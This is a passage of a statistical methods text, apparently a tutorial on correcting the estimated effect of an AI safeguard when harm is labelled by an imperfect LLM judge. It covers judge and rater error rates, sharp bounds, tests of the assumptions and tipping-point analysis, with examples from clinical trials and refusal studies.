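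A test of this calibration used 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems. The calibration carried over to three of the other systems, including one with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose average score was 0.31 lower than predicted. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the test shows whether a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not whether either judges harm correctly.

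This check is useful for safeguards because it can reveal a problem even when the judge's error rates are equal across arms. In the control arm of the running example, 75% of flagged responses and 8% of passed ones are harmful. Applying those shares to the safeguard arm predicts a harm rate of 0.32, well above the true 0.24, because a smaller share of flags is correct when harm is rarer. A developer who skipped the check would estimate an effect of −0.09. With human labels for about 130 randomly chosen responses from the safeguard arm, the check would detect the problem four times out of five. But like the test for equal error rates, it can easily miss a smaller gap.

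### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but the evidence on how well raters agree is mixed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the team agreed with 95% of their decisions about harm in a review of 90 assignments. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, two readers, one of them a language model, agreed on only 67% to 73% of job postings before discussion (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54). Most of their disagreements were about what counts as remote work, and a single written rule settled those.

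If the raters' error rates are the same in both arms, the corrected estimate is multiplied by the raters' Youden's index. Raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would turn −0.20 into −0.18. Their errors would also make the judge look less accurate than it is, by different amounts in each arm. If the raters and the judge err independently, the example judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.80 in the safeguard arm and 0.85 in the control arm, when it is 0.90 in both. Harm is rarer in the safeguard arm, so more of the responses that raters call harmful there are harmless, and the judge seems to miss harm when it correctly passes them. Rater errors alone can therefore produce a significant difference in the judge's apparent sensitivity between the arms.

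Rater errors distort a single harm rate more than a difference between two rates. At a true harm rate of 1%, the same raters would report about 6%, most of it false alarms. Having a second rater independently check the responses that the first called harmful would remove many of these false alarms, and takes little work when there are few responses to check. When the criterion does not settle whether a response is harmful, the developer can calculate the results twice, once with each way of resolving the unclear cases, as the job postings study did.

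Hiding the arm from the raters does not make their errors equal between arms, because an apology or a long list of warnings may sway a person as well as a judge. The corrected estimate could then still exaggerate the benefit. Having subject experts label a small sample from both arms, with more time and care, would show whether this is happening.

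## What can be said without enough human labels

A developer with no human labels can still use the verdicts to rule out some error rates for the judge. If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the verdicts also put upper and lower bounds on the safeguard's effect. If the rates may differ between arms, the developer can calculate how large the difference would have to be to change the conclusion.

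### Bounds from the judge's own verdicts

Jiang and Ding derive bounds for a test in which uptake is recorded correctly and the judge's errors depend only on the true outcome. They state the result for a positive effect, so counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones is easiest. In the running example, the true complier effect is then +0.20, the Wald estimate from the judge's labels is +0.14, and Youden's index remains 0.70.

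The judge labels 80% of harmless responses harmless, and also 10% of harmful ones. Any group of cases is a mixture of the two kinds, so the share that the judge labels harmless must lie between 0.10 and 0.80. The developer doesn't know these two limits, but can calculate the judged rate for four groups:

| Group | Where the rate comes from | Judged harmless | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | Checked cases in the control arm | 0.73 | 0.90 |
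| Never-takers | Unchecked cases in the safeguard arm | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Compliers with the check | Checked cases, safeguard arm minus control arm | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Compliers without the check | Unchecked cases, control arm minus safeguard arm | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Since the highest judged rate is 0.73, the judge must recognise at least 73% of harmless responses. The lowest is 0.31, so it can pass at most 31% of harmful ones, which means that its sensitivity is at least 0.69. Youden's index is therefore at least 0.73 − 0.31 = 0.42. Writing *M* and *N* for the highest and lowest of the four rates, the bounds on the complier effect are

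$$\tau'_c \;\le\; \tau_c \;\le\; \frac{\tau'_c}{M - N}, \qquad \text{here} \quad 0.14 \le \tau_c \le \frac{0.14}{0.42} = 0.33$$

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them fits the data. The effect is 0.14 if the judge is perfect and 0.33 if the judge is as poor as the data allow. In the latter case, always-takers never produce harm and never-takers always do.

A better judge would raise the lower bound but not change the upper bound. The judge's errors shrink the estimate and the spread of the four rates by the same factor, so the upper bound always equals the true effect divided by the spread of the true rates (0.20 / 0.60 here). The upper bound is useful only if the true rates differ widely between groups. In a plain comparison with full uptake, there are no always-takers or never-takers, so the spread equals the estimated effect and the upper bound is 1.

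Jiang and Ding use a trial of two kinds of emergency surgery for a ruptured aorta to show how wide the bounds can be. Some patients did not have the operation they were assigned, and the outcome was survival after 30 days. The ordinary estimate of the complier effect was 0.131. If the outcome was recorded with errors, the index could be as low as 0.141 and the effect could be anywhere from 0.131 to 0.928. Hospitals seldom get survival wrong, so this only illustrates the method. If the errors were instead in the record of which operation patients had, the effect would be between 0.074 and 0.131.

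The bounds also don't account for sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the surgery estimate already included zero, so the lower bound of 0.131 does not show that the choice of operation mattered. In the running example with 1,000 cases per arm, the upper bound of 0.33 would have a standard error of about 0.09, mainly because each arm has only about 100 always-takers and 100 never-takers.

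To allow for this, Jiang and Ding first compute a confidence interval for the ordinary estimate. For each value in it, they compute a second interval for the true effect, then report the range that covers all these second intervals. For the vitamin A trial described earlier, the bounds on the effect on infant survival were 0.003 and 0.252, but the confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 1. Nearly all the infants survived in every group, so the data gave little information about how accurately the trial had recorded deaths. A test of a very safe model would have the same problem.

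A developer can sometimes narrow the bounds without any human labels by also running the judge on responses that are almost all harmless or almost all harmful. Suppose the judge flags 22% of answers to ordinary benign questions and 85% of answers from a model trained to comply with every request. The judge's false positive rate is then at most 0.22 and its sensitivity at least 0.85, which raises the minimum index to 0.63 and lowers the upper bound on the effect to 0.22. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on these responses as on those in the test, which audits of safety judges give good reason to doubt.

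### What the testable inequalities can detect

The calculation can also give an impossible answer, which means at least one assumption is wrong. Jiang and Ding report such a case in the flu vaccination experiment, where the hospital records would need an accuracy of at least 1.004.

The estimated hospitalisation rate for vaccinated compliers is −0.4%, which is impossible. The estimate comes from patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalised. In the group whose doctors got no letter, there were 30 such patients out of 1,407, or 2.13%, all of them always-takers. The letter group should contain the same share of hospitalised always-takers, plus any vaccinated compliers who went to hospital, so its share should be at least as high, but it was 31 out of 1,484, or 2.09%.

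The counts that Jiang and Ding publish do not support their p-value of below one in a billion. A one-sided test of 31 in 1,484 against 30 in 1,407 gives a p-value of about 0.47. *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes* (Richardson, Evans and Robins, 2011) analysed almost the same data and put the probability of a violation among vaccinated patients at 0.54. That calculation also treats patients as independent, although the experiment randomised doctors. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that the data do not show which patients shared a doctor, so standard errors will tend to be too small.

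The way the experiment worked gives a better reason to doubt the assumptions. *Instrumental Variables* notes that a doctor who gets a letter about flu may take other precautions besides vaccinating. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) supports an earlier argument that the exclusion restriction is less plausible for always-takers than for never-takers. If there are no defiers, a violation among vaccinated patients would mean that the letter affected always-takers, who would have had the vaccine anyway.

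In a safety test, a clear violation of the inequalities could mean that the instruction affects harm directly, that some prompts are defiers, or that the judge or the uptake record errs differently in the two arms. But the inequalities detect only large problems. If the judge's sensitivity in the running example stays at 0.90, its false positive rate in the safeguard arm could be as high as 0.92 without violating them, even though a rate of 0.35 is enough to hide the effect.

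The test is this weak because 80% of the prompts are compliers, whose outcomes can legitimately differ between the arms. With 10% compliers and 45% each of always-takers and never-takers, a fall in the false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.10 would cause a violation. The share of cases both checked and flagged would be 0.107 in the safeguard arm and 0.122 in the control arm. Even then, the developer would need about 6,000 cases per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the violation with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

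The data can pass the test even when the judge's error rates differ between the two arms. The useless safeguard from earlier, whose only effect is to halve the judge's false positive rate, satisfies all the inequalities. The sharp bounds would then put its benefit between 0.075 and 0.19, although the true benefit is zero.

Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, similarly warn that, in general, passing a test of the assumptions "does not validate such a model". They developed tests for a weaker set of inequalities that allows defiers, and applied them to a study of 3,010 men that used living near a college as an instrument for education. The tests rejected the assumptions when the analysis adjusted only for work experience, but not when it also adjusted for race and region. The full adjustment split the men into 819 subgroups, with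 fewer than four men in each on average, so the test had little chance of finding a violation.

Richardson and colleagues argue in terms of probability that once the inequalities hold, the data give no further reason to believe the exclusion restriction, so anyone who doubted it for other reasons should still doubt it. The same reasoning applies to the assumption that judge errors are equal.

### Finding the tipping point

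A *tipping-point analysis* drops the assumption of equal errors and asks how unequal they would have to be to overturn the result. Jiang and Ding use the same arm-by-arm correction as before, but with assumed error rates instead of measured ones. Counting harmful responses again, with *f* for the false positive rate,

$$\tau_c = \frac{1}{0.80}\left[\frac{0.368 - f_1}{\text{Se}_1 - f_1} - \frac{0.48 - f_0}{\text{Se}_0 - f_0}\right]$$

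The developer first assumes plausible error rates for the judge in the control arm, perhaps from an old audit. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20, the corrected harm rate in that arm is 0.40. The next table varies the judge's error rates in the safeguard arm. The judged harm rates stay at 0.368 in the safeguard arm and 0.48 in the control arm, because the developer has already observed them.

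| Sensitivity, safeguard arm | Effect if *f*<sub>1</sub> = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | *f*<sub>1</sub> at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.27 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.23 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.00 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.147 |
| 0.60 | +0.22 | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.08 | 0.213 |

The tipping points lie on a straight line, where the safeguard arm's judged rate is what the judge would report if the true harm rate there were also 0.40:

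$$0.40\,\text{Se}_1 + 0.60\,f_1 = 0.368$$

The judge's false positive rate alone would have to fall from 0.20 to about 0.01 to cancel the benefit, or its sensitivity alone from 0.90 to 0.62. Smaller drops would be enough if both fell together, which could easily happen if the safeguard makes responses sound more responsible.

A developer who can give a range for each error rate can use the table to bound the effect. If the sensitivity in the safeguard arm is between 0.80 and 0.95 and the false positive rate between 0.15 and 0.25, the effect is between −0.08 and −0.29.

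How plausible a tipping point is depends on how much real judges' error rates change. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell by 0.24 and its false positive rate by 0.08. The same changes in the safeguard arm here would move the estimate to +0.07, overturning the result. Changes half as large would leave it at −0.08. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate rose by 0.06 on the stories, and a rise of that size alone would strengthen the estimate to −0.29.

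Sampling error brings the tipping point closer. With 1,000 cases per arm and a sensitivity of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval reaches zero when the safeguard arm's false positive rate falls to about 0.09, well before the estimate itself reaches zero. The developer should also repeat the analysis with other false positive rates for the control arm. If that rate were 0.25, the safeguard arm's rate would have to fall to about 0.08 to cancel the benefit, a drop of 0.17 instead of 0.19.

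The developer could report the result like this:

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both arms, the check lowers harm among compliers by 0.20. That benefit would disappear if, in the safeguard arm, the false positive rate were 0.01, the sensitivity were 0.62, or the false positive rate were 0.08 and the sensitivity 0.80.

This tells readers which change in the judge would matter, and they can compare it with whatever they know about the judge.

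### How much mislabelling would overturn a sign

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, makes this comparison for a different question: whether a refusal makes users less likely to continue a conversation. The study uses chat logs from 15 models and compares similar prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An LLM judge labels the treatment (whether the model refused), while the outcome (whether the user sent another message) is recorded in the log. The study has no instrument, so its reasoning applies to the Wald estimate but its formulas do not.

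For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 9.8 percentage points. Kireyev's figures imply a fall from about 31% to 21%. But some of the responses that the judge labelled as refusals may really have been answers. In the worst case, none of the users who got those answers wrote again, which would make refusals look more off-putting than they are. If *m*<sub>1</sub> is the observed continuation rate after labelled refusals and μ<sub>0</sub> the estimated rate without a refusal, the effect disappears when the mislabelled share reaches

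$$\varepsilon^{*} = 1 - \frac{m_1}{\mu_0} \approx 0.315$$

The simple formula overstates the margin for label errors because it holds the comparison rate fixed, but that rate changes as cases move between the groups. When Kireyev changed the labels in this worst-case way and reran the whole analysis, the sign flipped at 17.6%. A second judge, WildGuard, disagreed with only 4.5% of the refusal labels.

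The margin was much narrower for refusals that the judge had missed. For GPT-4o on risky prompts, the effect would disappear if 3.1% of the responses judged to be answers were really refusals and all of those users had kept writing. WildGuard labelled 2.4% of these responses as refusals. Kireyev also replaced all the original labels with WildGuard's. The seven results that had shown a significant drop (two for GPT-4o, on different sets of chats) all still showed a drop, and six stayed significant, though the confidence intervals for the relabelled results did not account for repeated messages from the same users.

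How often two judges disagree is only a rough guide to how often either is wrong, because judges can make the same mistakes, as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did.

A developer can do a similar calculation for harm labels without assuming any error rates. Per 1,000 cases in the running example, the judge flags 112 fewer responses in the safeguard arm than in the control arm. If all its other verdicts were right, the benefit would disappear if the judge missed harm in 112 of the 632 responses it passed in the safeguard arm (18%), or if 112 of its 480 flags in the control arm (23%) were false alarms.

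The judge in the example raises 120 false alarms in the control arm, which is more than enough to cancel the benefit by that calculation. The benefit is still real because the judge raises even more in the safeguard arm. A threshold for one kind of error can therefore mislead in either direction if the other errors are not zero, so the two-rate table is a safer basis for a conclusion.
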